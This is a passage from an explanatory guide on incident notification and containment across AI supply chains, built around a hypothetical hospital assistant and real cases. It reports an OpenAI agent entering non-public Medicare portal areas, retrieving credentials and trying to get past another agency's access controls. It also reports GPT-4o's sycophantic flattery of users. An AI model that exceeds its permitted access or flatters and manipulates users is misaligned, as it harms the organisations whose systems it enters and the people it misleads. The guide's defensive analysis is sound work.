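Services Australia runs Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and publishes statistics on health spending through an online portal. In June, an experimental OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending gained access to parts of the portal that weren't public. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

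Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The Guardian reported the dates on which Services Australia notified the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, and first contacted OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) summarises the Guardian's reporting.

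| Date in Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | OpenAI's agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Security staff find the email during a "daily sweep" of the inbox | 84 |
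| 14 September | Staff begin checking the claim, and the head of information security alerts other technology executives | 87 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness, and the agency tells the Signals Directorate | 88 |
| About 19 September | The news reaches the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details, and officials hold a technical briefing with the company | 95 |
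| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the incident public | 97 |

Many accounts date the access to 18 June, because it was still the 18th in the United States. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press report, carries a correction to that date. The same confusion could easily delay three companies in different time zones by an hour, so a shared log should use one time zone.

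For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. That was a failure of monitoring, which giving notice couldn't have fixed. OpenAI found the activity while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs, after a July break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Services Australia hadn't noticed anything either. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

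The next 29 days are harder to defend. Kwon said the company had wanted a fuller picture before it contacted anyone affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). OpenAI had some reason to wait, since it was still working out what its agents had done on several websites, and a vague message might have alarmed a government without helping it. But the portal's weakness was still there when Services Australia checked on 15 September, 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the incident, and anyone else could have found it in that time.

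The extra weeks didn't make the notice accurate, either. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) and Bot Mutiny both report that OpenAI, in its public account less than three weeks later, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between. If so, the first notice was partial anyway, and OpenAI could have sent it in August.

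Delay can also destroy the recipient's evidence. An organisation that keeps server logs for 90 days would have had one week of them left when OpenAI's email arrived, and none by the briefing on day 95.

### The government's twelve days

OpenAI offered in its first email to brief the agency's security staff and supply evidence. Twelve days passed before the agency asked for details.

The first delay occurred because the email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. It waited there for more than 35 hours, which suggests that the first day's check missed it. Services Australia has a cyber security operations centre that works around the clock, so someone was presumably on duty when the email arrived at 2:42 a.m. Forwarding the inbox to that centre would have been an inexpensive fix.

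The wording of OpenAI's email may also have slowed the response. The email was about a "security vulnerability", and an inbox for public tips presumably gets many of those, some of them worthless. Staff tested whether the weakness was real, as they would with any tip. That was a sensible way to handle a bug report, but less so when OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had already used the weakness, and held the records of what the agent did. Government Services Minister Katy Gallagher said officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had been doing until the briefing on 22 September.

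Services Australia therefore made the same mistake as OpenAI, though a smaller one. Each organisation tried to establish the facts alone before talking to the other, which had the information it was missing.

Albanese blamed the company, saying it had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was also unacceptable. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, points to OpenAI's use of a public mailbox instead of direct contact with the government. The company had better routes. Bot Mutiny cites a Guardian report that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman didn't mention the incident.

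Services Australia wasn't OpenAI's customer in this incident. The agency hadn't bought the agent, had no contract covering it and appeared on no list of incident contacts. Public inboxes for security tips exist so that strangers can report problems, and OpenAI used one for that purpose. Its mistake was to rely on the inbox alone when it could also have phoned the Signals Directorate.

A single call to a national body might also have reached the other agencies sooner. OpenAI told Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, a New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September.

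In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and admitted that it should have handled its response better. Kwon said at the hearing that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that his company would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had found no such case involving Australian government systems, so it had not had to give such notice there.

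The case is simpler than the hospital's in one way, because OpenAI built the model, ran the agent and held the records, with no software firm between it and the agency. In the hospital's case, the warning has to pass through a software firm under two separate contracts, and the hospital group has almost as little connection to the model company as Services Australia had to OpenAI.

### A customer finds what the provider missed

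A warning may also need to go in the other direction. In 2023, hackers whom the US government linked to China read email that Microsoft hosted for government agencies and other customers. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private-sector experts, investigated the intrusion and published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in 2024.

The US State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion in mid-June 2023, because the department's security team had written a rule to look for unusual patterns in a log of opened emails. The rule had produced false alarms before, but the team investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft on 16 June, about a day after the first signs. Microsoft's investigators then established that the hackers had reached 22 organisations and more than 500 people.

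The State Department could run this check because it paid for a more expensive licence that included the log. Customers on cheaper licences didn't have the log, so they couldn't have made the same discovery. After the intrusion, Microsoft agreed to give more customers these logs at no extra charge.

The customer in this case had noticed an odd pattern in its own records and had a phone number to call, but it didn't know how the hackers had got in or that anyone else was affected. The provider could see across all its customers, so it could find out how the hackers had got in and who else was affected, but only after somebody told it to look.

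The software firm's thirty hospitals could be in the same position. If only two pay for access to conversation logs, those two are the most likely to notice that the assistant keeps reassuring people with swollen legs, and the other 28 depend on them to report it. Charging extra for logs means fewer hospitals can use them to warn the firm early, so it may do better to give every hospital access.

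### Contacts that work at night

Microsoft had good reason to take the State Department seriously because it was a large customer. But a hospital's night manager who calls a model provider's general number will probably reach a recording.

Each company should give the others a main contact and a backup for incidents, listed by role, with a phone number that reaches whoever is on duty. The contact needs the authority to wake an engineer and to order the preservation of logs. An account manager usually lacks that authority and is unavailable after business hours. The list should also give the account numbers, because the hospital's account with the software firm is different from the firm's account with the model company, and an engineer who searches for the wrong one will find nothing.

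The hospital group has no contract with the model company, so the software firm has to connect them. The firm could promise to bring the model company onto the call within a set time, or get permission for the hospital to use the model company's emergency contact if the firm's only on-call engineer doesn't answer.

A sender can be sure a notice has been received only when a person replies. If nobody acknowledges a serious notice within ten minutes, the sender should try the backup contact, then an executive. An hour may be more realistic when the recipient has no existing relationship with the sender, such as an agency whose system an AI agent has entered. After that, the sender should phone the organisation's switchboard or the national cyber security agency. Organisations that publish an address for outsiders can help by forwarding messages sent there to whoever is on duty.

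### How many notices are too many

A model company with 5,000 business customers can't treat every odd reply as an emergency. If each customer sent one notice a week, about 714 would arrive every day. Reviewing them at fifteen minutes each would take 22 people working full time, and a report of a blood clot might wait behind a complaint about a rude reply.

A higher threshold for giving notice also has a drawback. If all thirty hospitals wait until they have each seen three similar mistakes before telling the software firm, and each has seen two, the firm will not have been told about any of the 60 bad replies.

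The companies can avoid most of this by setting a different reporting threshold at each step. Hospitals report freely to the software firm, which knows the product and can recognize that two complaints from each of thirty hospitals are one problem. The firm tells the model company only about serious harm or a pattern that its own prompt and documents can't explain. If someone has been badly hurt, the hospital reports it directly to both companies.

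Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has a threshold for telling outsiders, but that its public account of the Australian incidents doesn't say what it is. The company did say that its agents' activity at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare fell below the threshold, because the data they retrieved seemed to be public. Separate attempts to get past the institute's access controls had failed. A threshold based on what an agent managed to take would leave out those attempts, which a security team would surely want to know about. OpenAI told the institute anyway, two weeks after it had told Services Australia.

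Having many organisations to notify is a weak excuse for delay in such cases. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide by October, when it was spending over $500,000 a day on its review. One person could phone 100 organisations, at ten minutes each, in about 17 hours.

### Severity levels with deadlines

With agreed severity levels, the night manager does not have to work out what "urgent" means. In this example, the deadlines run from when an employee recognises the problem, and each company that passes the notice on gets another period of the same length.

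| Level | When it applies | Tell the next company | Open a joint call | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone has suffered serious harm or soon could, and the fault may still be active | 15 minutes, by phone | 30 minutes | Every hour |
| 2 | Serious harm happened or nearly happened, but the fault has stopped; or an AI agent has entered an outsider's system without permission | 4 hours, by phone | 8 hours | Twice a day |
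| 3 | Minor harm, or a repeated fault that could cause it | 2 working days, in writing | If anyone asks | Weekly |
| 4 | A single error with no harm and little chance of any | Monthly summary | None | None |

Companies should choose times that their night staff can meet. These levels don't replace any legal deadline. They are safer to use if the higher level applies when the facts are unclear, and if anyone can raise the level but only the incident commander can lower it.

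The patient's clot is a level 1 incident at 8:12 p.m. The hospital switches off symptom questions at 8:15, so its own patients are no longer at risk from new replies. The night manager should still keep the incident at level 1 rather than drop it to level 2, because the assistant is answering the same questions at 29 other hospitals. If the hospital reached the software firm at 8:20, the firm has until 8:35 to call the model company. If the firm switches off symptom questions everywhere at 9:20, and the model company has found no sign of the same advice in other products by 11 p.m., the commander can then lower the level and some of the engineers can stop work for the night.

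If a nurse had caught the bad reply before it harmed the patient, the incident would still have started at level 1, because the next patient to ask might have been harmed. An outdated car park charge in one reply would be level 4, and nobody at the model company needs to hear about it.

The Medicare incident would have been level 2 when OpenAI's security team recorded it, so Services Australia would have received a phone call within four hours. Even if the team had rated it level 3, a written notice would have been due by Friday 14 August, nearly four weeks before OpenAI sent its email.

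False alarms are the main threat to a scheme like this. If nine out of ten level 1 calls turn out to be nothing, the engineer who receives them will start ignoring them. The companies can check the share of false alarms every few months and tighten the definition of level 1 if it is too high. They shouldn't criticise the person who made the call, because the next night manager will hear about it and wait until morning to call.

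## Stopping the harm and finding the cause

When the joint call starts at 8:35 p.m., the hospital group has already switched off symptom questions for its own patients. At 29 other hospitals, a patient with a swollen calf can still ask the assistant about it. The people on the call have to decide how much more to switch off.

### From one feature to all traffic

The companies can stop the harm at five levels. A wider stop protects more people, but it also does more damage of its own.

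| What stops | Who decides | Who to consult | Harm the stop can do | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user or feature, such as symptom questions at one hospital | Hospital group, if it has a switch; otherwise the software firm | The nurses who will take the messages | Patients wait longer for an answer | Switch it back on after tests, with a clinician's approval |
| One customer: the whole assistant at one hospital group | Hospital group | Software firm, about tasks in progress | Appointment requests stop too, some of them halfway through | Restart, then check every message and booking from the gap |
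| One application, at all thirty hospitals | Software firm | Each hospital's duty manager | Thirty hospitals need extra staff at the same time | Reopen a few hospitals first, with nurses reading the replies |
| One model version | Model company, for everyone; software firm, for its own product | Customers that use the version | Old faults return, and products built around the new version may break | Release a corrected version to a few customers first |
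| All traffic from an account, or to the model | Model company, or the cloud platform that runs the model | The account holder, who knows which businesses depend on it | Safe products stop along with the dangerous one | Restore each customer once it meets written conditions |

Responders should usually choose the narrowest stop that covers everyone who may be at risk. By 8:40, the night manager's local stop is too narrow. Responders don't have to try narrower stops first. If an AI agent is deleting records at every hospital, the software firm should shut down the whole application immediately.

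Shutting the assistant off completely can hurt patients too. Suppose patients at the thirty hospitals send 600 messages an hour, 40 of them symptom questions. If a nurse needs six minutes for each message, answering the symptom questions would take four nurses, and answering everything would take sixty. The hospitals probably can't find sixty nurses at 9 p.m., so some patients, possibly including one with a clot, would wait until morning.

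The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, has proposed a similar set of actions for developers of advanced models. As Tech Policy Press (2024) described it, a developer can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, disable features, restrict certain uses or, as a last resort, shut the model down. These actions fit misuse better than malfunction. Blocking a user makes sense against a criminal, but here it would cut off the patient who was hurt. Limiting requests would mean that fewer patients got the bad advice, but it wouldn't help those who still did.

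The software firm can consult the other hospitals without waiting for their permission. It could tell them at 9:05 that symptom questions will stop at 9:20, giving each fifteen minutes to put a nurse on the queue. A hospital with no nurse to spare could ask for a fixed message that tells patients which number to call.

Restarting should require more agreement than stopping, because a premature restart could injure another patient, while an unnecessary stop may take up a night of nurses' time. The companies could let each one stop its own part alone, but require the hospital's clinicians and the software firm to agree before symptom questions return. Each stop also needs a set time for review, so that a cautious lawyer can't keep the assistant off for a month by not replying.

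### Microsoft's one-hour test

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* tests a containment plan by whether responders can carry out at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the root cause.

The hospital group passes because its night manager needed only a few minutes. But other companies in the supply chain can still fail. If nobody awake at the software firm can switch off symptom questions, the night manager's speed does not protect the other 29 hospitals. Each company should therefore run the test separately, preferably at night. The hour also starts only when someone declares an incident, so a company that argues until Thursday about whether to declare one can still pass.

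Microsoft divides the repair into three stages. In the first hour, responders block inputs known to cause harm, turn on content filters or restrict access. Within 24 hours they extend those measures to related cases. Over the following days or weeks, engineers fix the fault at its source, for example by changing the model or a safety classifier.

The second stage matters in the hospital's case because a filter that blocks "swollen calf" would miss a patient who writes that her leg is puffy, and another whose clot has already reached her lung and made her short of breath. For this reason, Microsoft regards lists of blocked inputs as temporary measures.

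Each stage also needs a named owner, written conditions for starting and finishing, and a monitoring period afterwards. With three companies, the owner may change between stages. The hospital stops the feature, the software firm widens the filter, and the model company may have to retrain a model. If the software firm considers its work finished when the filter goes live, and the model company is still waiting for a formal request, the temporary filter can stay in place for months.

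### OpenAI could cut off its model, but not the toy

In November 2025, OpenAI used one of the widest stops against FoloToy, the Singapore company that makes Kumma, a $99 teddy bear with a speaker inside. Researchers from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, had tested the bear. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reported that it told them where to find knives, pills and matches. In conversations lasting up to an hour, it also discussed sex in graphic detail and brought up new sexual topics itself.

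The report came out on 13 November. The next day, PIRG said OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). OpenAI confirmed the suspension to Veltman (*Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI*, 2025) and said its ban on endangering or sexualising children applied to every developer using its API. FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma but then paused sales of all its products, according to Futurism's *Not Playing Around*.

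OpenAI didn't need FoloToy's consent to suspend its access, and it did so about a day after the findings became public. But OpenAI could cut off only its own models. Kumma used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default and let owners choose others, and it was running a model from the French company Mistral when it explained step by step how to light a match, so OpenAI's suspension couldn't prevent that. Only FoloToy could take the bear off sale, and pausing sales doesn't affect bears that families already own. To fix those bears, FoloToy had to change the safety rules in its cloud system, which it later said it had done.

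It is less clear who decided that the bear could return. FoloToy resumed sales after about a week. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that the menu where owners choose Kumma's model included two GPT-5.1 models, but neither company would confirm that OpenAI had restored access. AFP reported that the bear now used Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Both reports could be right, since owners had a choice of models.

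FoloToy's announcement of its return didn't mention OpenAI. The company's later account, *Building AI Toys for Families*, described the pause as FoloToy's own choice and cited a PIRG retest that found Kumma "better behaved". That retest is better evidence than FoloToy's internal audit because PIRG wasn't selling the toy. But according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI never disclosed the terms of the suspension, so parents couldn't know whether lifting it depended on passing a test. A model company that suspends the hospitals' supplier should state in writing its conditions for lifting the suspension, including the test and the name of the person who will judge the results.

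Model companies may also know little about the products they are stopping. In December, OpenAI was still checking whether another toymaker, Alilo, was using its API. PIRG later tried signing up as a developer with several providers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, while Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors, according to Futurism's *Model Behavior*. A provider that knows so little about its customers has even more reason to phone the account holder before suspending access.

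### Only OpenAI could bring back the earlier GPT-4o

FoloToy could at least switch to another company's model. In April 2025, ChatGPT users who disliked an update to GPT-4o had no way to restore the earlier version themselves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model too eager to please, so that it flattered people, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

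OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a Tuesday post by Sam Altman that fits these dates, in which he wrote that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones.

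OpenAI made the model, wrote the prompt and ran the product, so it had no other company to persuade, but it still needed a day to reverse the update safely. The people on the hospital's call should therefore plan to switch off the feature or change the prompt in the first hour, and roll back the model later. The software firm might roll back faster than OpenAI did, because it would be moving only one product to an older version of the model.

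OpenAI also had warnings before the release from some of its expert testers, who felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It went ahead because the formal tests looked good and the users in a small trial liked the model, a decision it later called wrong. It hadn't announced the update in advance either, because it expected the change to be subtle. If a model company doesn't tell the software firm about an update, the firm's engineers could spend the first evening searching their own prompt for a fault that the update caused.

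### CrowdStrike's customers had to do much of the recovery

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the security company released an update to its software on customers' Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. Computers that received it began to crash, causing a widespread outage.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch between one part of the software, which supplied 20 values, and another, which expected 21. The mismatch had existed since February, but earlier updates allowed anything in the 21st position, so the software never had to read it. The July update required a check of the 21st value, and the software crashed trying to read one that didn't exist.

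CrowdStrike alone had decided when to send the update, and it hadn't released this type of update in stages, but it needed help to complete the recovery. According to Intelligent Tech Channels, a fix on CrowdStrike's servers could revive some machines that were stuck restarting, but only if they had a strong network connection. In *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), CrowdStrike thanked customers and partners for working around the clock to restore systems. By 29 July, ten days after the update, about 99% of the usual number of computers were connected to CrowdStrike again. That figure doesn't measure the financial cost to customers or the hours their staff worked.

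The hospitals could face a similar division of work. If the model company withdraws a faulty version at 10 p.m., the next patient gets better advice, but patients who asked at 6 p.m. are still following the faulty advice to rest their legs. Even if the hospitals had nothing to do with the fault, they have to find and phone those patients. The incident commander should therefore start a list of affected patients while the engineers are still working.

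CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over when and where they receive these updates. A model company could do the same, with suppliers to hospitals among the last to receive each new version. But CrowdStrike sends these updates to catch new kinds of attack quickly, so delaying them can leave customers exposed. Similarly, a software firm that postpones every model update also postpones the safety fixes.

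### Saving and replaying the exchange

CrowdStrike's engineers could trace the crashes to one missing value. Microsoft warns that people investigating an AI incident may only be able to narrow down the contributing factors, because harmful behaviour can come from the combination of training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents and the user's situation.

The companies first need to save the log fields that CoSAI recommends, including the prompts, replies, model version and tool calls. To replay the incident, they also need the system prompt in use that evening, any safety filter results, and the model's settings, including the one that controls how much its answers vary.

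Switching off a feature usually leaves all this intact, but editing the prompt may not, so the firm's engineer should save a copy first, which takes a minute.

The investigators then replay the exchange on a copy of the system, because altering the live assistant could require contacting the regulator first. Using a copy also lets them replace real tools with dummy versions. Otherwise, an assistant that can book appointments might make many real bookings during the test.

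They should replay the whole conversation, because the last message alone may not reproduce the fault. Kumma tended to steer away from sexual topics when the researchers raised them early, but its safeguards failed in longer exchanges. In the patient's case, an earlier message in which she said she was anxious might have made the assistant more reassuring.

One replay is not enough, because the same question can produce different answers, as Murray and colleagues found with the toys. If the assistant gives a dangerous reply 9% of the time, ten replays have a 39% chance of showing nothing wrong. With fifty replays, that chance falls below 1%.

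Before the tests, clinicians should define a dangerous reply, perhaps as one that doesn't tell a patient with a swollen calf after surgery to seek medical help that day. Graders shouldn't know which version produced each reply, because an engineer who suspects the model may judge its replies more harshly.

The investigators then change one layer at a time, such as the model, the prompt or the leaflet, and keep everything else the same. If they change the prompt and the model together and the fault disappears, they won't know which change removed it.

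### When neither change explains the harm alone

Suppose the software firm changed its prompt on Tuesday to ask for shorter, more reassuring replies, and the model company released a new version of the model on Thursday. The firm's engineers replay the patient's conversation 1,000 times with each combination of old or new prompt and old or new model, and count the dangerous replies.

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
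|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 4 in 1,000 (0.4%) | 6 in 1,000 (0.6%) |
| **New model** | 7 in 1,000 (0.7%) | 90 in 1,000 (9.0%) |

The new prompt adds 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate when used with the old model, and the new model adds 0.3 when used with the old prompt. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. If the two effects added up, the new prompt and new model together would fail about 0.9% of the time, but they fail ten times as often.

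Perhaps the old model warned patients about clots even when the prompt asked it to be brief and reassuring, while the new model follows instructions more closely and leaves the warning out. The engineers could test this explanation by adding an instruction to the new prompt to always mention urgent warning signs.

Anyone who ran only some of these tests could blame the wrong company, even while reporting the results honestly. The model company could restore the old prompt, see the rate fall from 9.0% to 0.7%, and conclude that the software firm caused the harm. The firm could restore the old model, see the rate fall to 0.6%, and blame the model company. Each company could also test its own change against the other's old version before release and find almost nothing wrong.

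Similarly, OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes to GPT-4o had each looked beneficial alone but may have made the model sycophantic when combined. CrowdStrike's crash also required both the February mismatch and the July update.

Restoring the old prompt is probably the better first step, whoever was at fault, because it takes minutes and affects only one product. The model company should still search for other customers whose prompts ask for brief, reassuring answers, since their users may be at risk too.

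Going back doesn't make the assistant safe, however, because even the old model with the old prompt gave 4 dangerous replies in 1,000. Forty symptom questions an hour is 960 a day, so if they all resembled the patient's question, the thirty hospitals would see about four dangerous replies a day, compared with 86 under the new combination. Clinicians should decide whether four a day is still too many, and they may well require a nurse to read these replies before patients do.

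At 30 seconds per reply, one person would need more than 33 hours to grade 4,000 replies. On the first evening, the companies could instead run 100 replays of each combination, which four people could grade in about 50 minutes. They would expect about nine dangerous replies from the new combination and no more than one from each of the others, a large enough difference to guide a temporary repair.

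Each additional changed layer doubles the number of combinations to test. If the hospital had also revised its leaflet that week, there would be eight, and with five changed layers there would be 32. The investigators can save time by first checking that the fault disappears when every layer goes back to last week's version. They can then reapply each change on its own, and test pairs if no single change brings the fault back.

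A proposed repair also needs many tests. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 100 replies, the testers need about 300 replies without a failure. Real patients will still phrase things in ways the testers didn't think of, so the watch period has to continue after the product starts answering symptom questions again.

### Obstacles to sharing evidence

These tests depend on records held by different companies, and each may have reasons not to share them. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways to improve AI security. The group ranked sharing information and incidents second for importance but sixth for cost-effectiveness. This is a small group's opinion about security rather than bad medical advice. Still, the gap between the two rankings is plausible,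 because a company that shares evidence takes on a legal risk while much of the benefit goes to others.

The patient's conversation is personal data about her health, so the model company may have no right to see it. The software firm, which already handles the data for the hospital, can write a version with a different name, dates and personal details, and replay both. If both produce the fault at about the same rate, the model company can work from the altered version. If the fault disappears in the altered version, one of the changed details matters, which helps narrow down the cause. The altered text might still identify her if her case is unusual, so someone at the hospital should check it before the software firm shares it.

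Companies can often protect their trade secrets more easily than they expect, by exchanging test results instead. In the example above, the software firm doesn't have to reveal its system prompt, and the model company doesn't have to explain how it trained the new version. The software firm can run all four combinations itself, provided the model company keeps the old version available. If the model company has to run the tests, a few named engineers could see the prompt under an agreement that limits its use to this incident. The companies could also use a neutral testing firm hired in advance.

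Legal privilege is harder to work around. It generally allows a company to keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court, so a lawyer may want to direct the whole investigation and share none of it. Giving a privileged report to another company can end the protection, especially if the two may sue each other. But in the United States, privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so sending a log to a lawyer doesn't make the log privileged.

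The companies can therefore keep two sets of documents. The shared one contains times, versions, settings and test results, such as "the new combination failed in 90 of 1,000 tests", and everyone writes it assuming that a judge may read it. Each company keeps the analysis of its own liability, such as "we should have caught this in March", with its lawyers. The rules differ between countries, so the lawyers should agree on this when they negotiate the contract.

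The parties can't recover deleted logs by agreement, but other records may contain some of the missing information. The hospital may have the doctor's photograph of the exchange, and its messaging system may have kept a copy of the reply. The firm's billing records might show which model it was using that evening. The investigators can use these records and a saved copy of the prompt to rebuild the exchange and test it. Their results would show how often the assistant gives such a reply, but not how many patients received one.

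Microsoft acknowledges that logs detailed enough for an investigation can conflict with privacy protections, and it advises organisations to agree on a compromise before an incident. The software firm could keep the assistant's full conversations for 60 days in a store that staff can open only after someone declares an incident, and suspend deletion as soon as they do. Some hospitals will refuse even that, but the firm can still keep every dated version of its prompts, leaflets and settings, none of which needs to contain patient data.

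## Public statements, redress and the joint review

Finding the cause can take weeks, but patients who received similar advice need to hear that night that it was wrong, and reporters may phone the next morning. The patient with the clot will also want to know who will help with her costs. A different company may be best placed for each of these jobs.

### Who tells patients, answers reporters and offers a remedy

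The hospital group should phone its patients, and the other 29 hospitals should phone theirs, because a nurse who hears that someone is short of breath can send an ambulance. If the software firm has the logs, it can give each hospital a list of patients who received similar replies. It can also post a correction in the same conversation as the bad advice, which will reach some people who don't answer the phone.

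Reporters will probably call the hospital first because the patient knows its name. The hospital can explain what it is doing for patients, but it may know little about other hospitals and products. One spokesperson can give the facts that the companies share and pass questions about each product to the company that makes it.

The hospital should also make the first offer of help, even if another company ends up paying. It could give the patient $3,000 for travel and lost wages within a week, confirm in writing that she keeps her right to sue, and try to recover the money from the software firm later. If the companies had to agree on their shares first, she might wait a year. The hospital risks not being repaid. The model companies' standard indemnities don't cover injuries, so the hospital's contract with the firm should cover early payments.

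### Agreed facts and separate opinions

The companies can all speak publicly without contradicting each other if they agree on rules beforehand. Joint statements contain only facts that all three have confirmed. Each company can publish its opinions under its own name, but it can't blame another company until that company has seen the evidence and had a fixed time to respond, such as one working day.

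The first joint statement might read:

> Our patient assistant gave wrong advice about a swollen leg after surgery. It no longer answers questions about symptoms at any of the thirty hospitals that use it. Nurses are phoning other patients who asked about leg pain or swelling. If your leg is swollen or painful after an operation, call your hospital now. If you are short of breath, call an ambulance. We don't yet know what caused the mistake. We will publish an update at noon tomorrow.

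The public statement leaves out the patient's clot, because her neighbours might recognise her from it. It also leaves out the model company's name, which the software firm may need permission to use.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, has a much stricter rule. Companies that help with an investigation sign a "party agreement" not to release information from it. According to the NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024), Boeing broke its agreement by giving reporters unpublished information and speculating about why a panel had blown out of one of its planes. In a letter to Boeing, the NTSB also objected to an engineer's remark that a separate event had nothing to do with design or manufacturing, because the investigation into that event was still open.

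Tesla made the best-known argument against this rule in 2018, after one of its cars hit a highway barrier and killed the driver, Walter Huang. Fortune (2018) reported that the company left the agreement because it thought banning the release of information for over a year harmed public safety, but the NTSB said it had removed Tesla for releasing information too early. Fox Business' *Tesla, NTSB clash over fatal car crash probe* reported that Tesla had already blamed driver error in a blog post a week after the crash.

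Tesla had an obvious interest in that explanation, but its objection to the delay was fair. NTSB investigations generally last 12 to 24 months, according to Digital Trends, and patients with swollen legs can't wait that long for a warning. Each of the AI companies should therefore be free to issue a safety warning without the others' approval. They should also extend the rule about blame to the patient. Huang was dead when Tesla blamed him and couldn't respond, and a woman recovering from a clot would struggle to answer a press release suggesting that she should have called a doctor.

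### Who responds after AI causes harm

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) provide some evidence of how companies have responded to past incidents. They studied the AI Incident Database as of 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports, mostly from news media. After sorting the incidents by who developed the system, who deployed it and who was harmed, they read 638 reports on the 48 incidents that had tagged responses. They also compared similar incidents with and without tagged responses.

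In the database, a developer produces all or part of an AI system, and a deployer is responsible for the system in use. The software firm could fit either definition, so the study can't separate the three companies in the hospital's case.

The database's editors meant to tag official responses from the companies responsible, but Richards and colleagues judged that only five of the 163 tagged reports met that definition. (One passage of the study gives the total as 64, but its figure of 97% failing the definition fits only 163.) The rest included reactions from victims and legislators, and comments companies made when reporters or regulators asked. Those comments often blamed a third party or the user. After a sepsis-prediction tool made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could tailor it. Even the official responses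 promised improvement without explaining what the company had learned or would do differently.

The same organisation had developed and deployed the AI system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. Having one identifiable company to blame therefore didn't make a response more likely. However, when other businesses deployed large technology companies' language models, Richards and colleagues found no responses from the companies that had made the models. They found several in similar cases where one company had both developed and deployed the model, such as Microsoft's Tay and Google's Gemini chatbots. They suggest that selling models through other businesses may have made the large companies less accountable.

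This is weak evidence about how often companies stay silent. The 33% figure represents about 16 incidents and includes reactions from people who had no part in building the system. The database relies on news reports, almost all in English, and a few contributors supply many of them. A model company might also have helped a victim privately, or said nothing because no reporter asked.

The researchers also noticed that organisations seemed to get more substantial responses than individual users. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay abused people online, but opened an inquiry within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. The pattern is based on few cases, but it gives the hospital group a reason to press the suppliers for an explanation on the patient's behalf instead of leaving her to do so herself.

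### Air Canada, Cursor and Replit

The company that the customer already knew did the talking in each of these cases.

| Case | Who spoke | Who paid | Did the model's maker appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | An airline representative by email, then the airline at a tribunal | Air Canada, by order | No; no supplier took part |
| Cursor's support bot | A cofounder, on Reddit and Hacker News | Cursor refunded the developer who had raised the problem | Not in the published accounts |
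| Replit's coding agent | The chief executive, on X | Replit promised a refund | Not in the published accounts |

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket, but the airline's policy didn't allow applications after travel. When he sent the airline a screenshot of the chat in February 2023, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that it had linked to the correct page.

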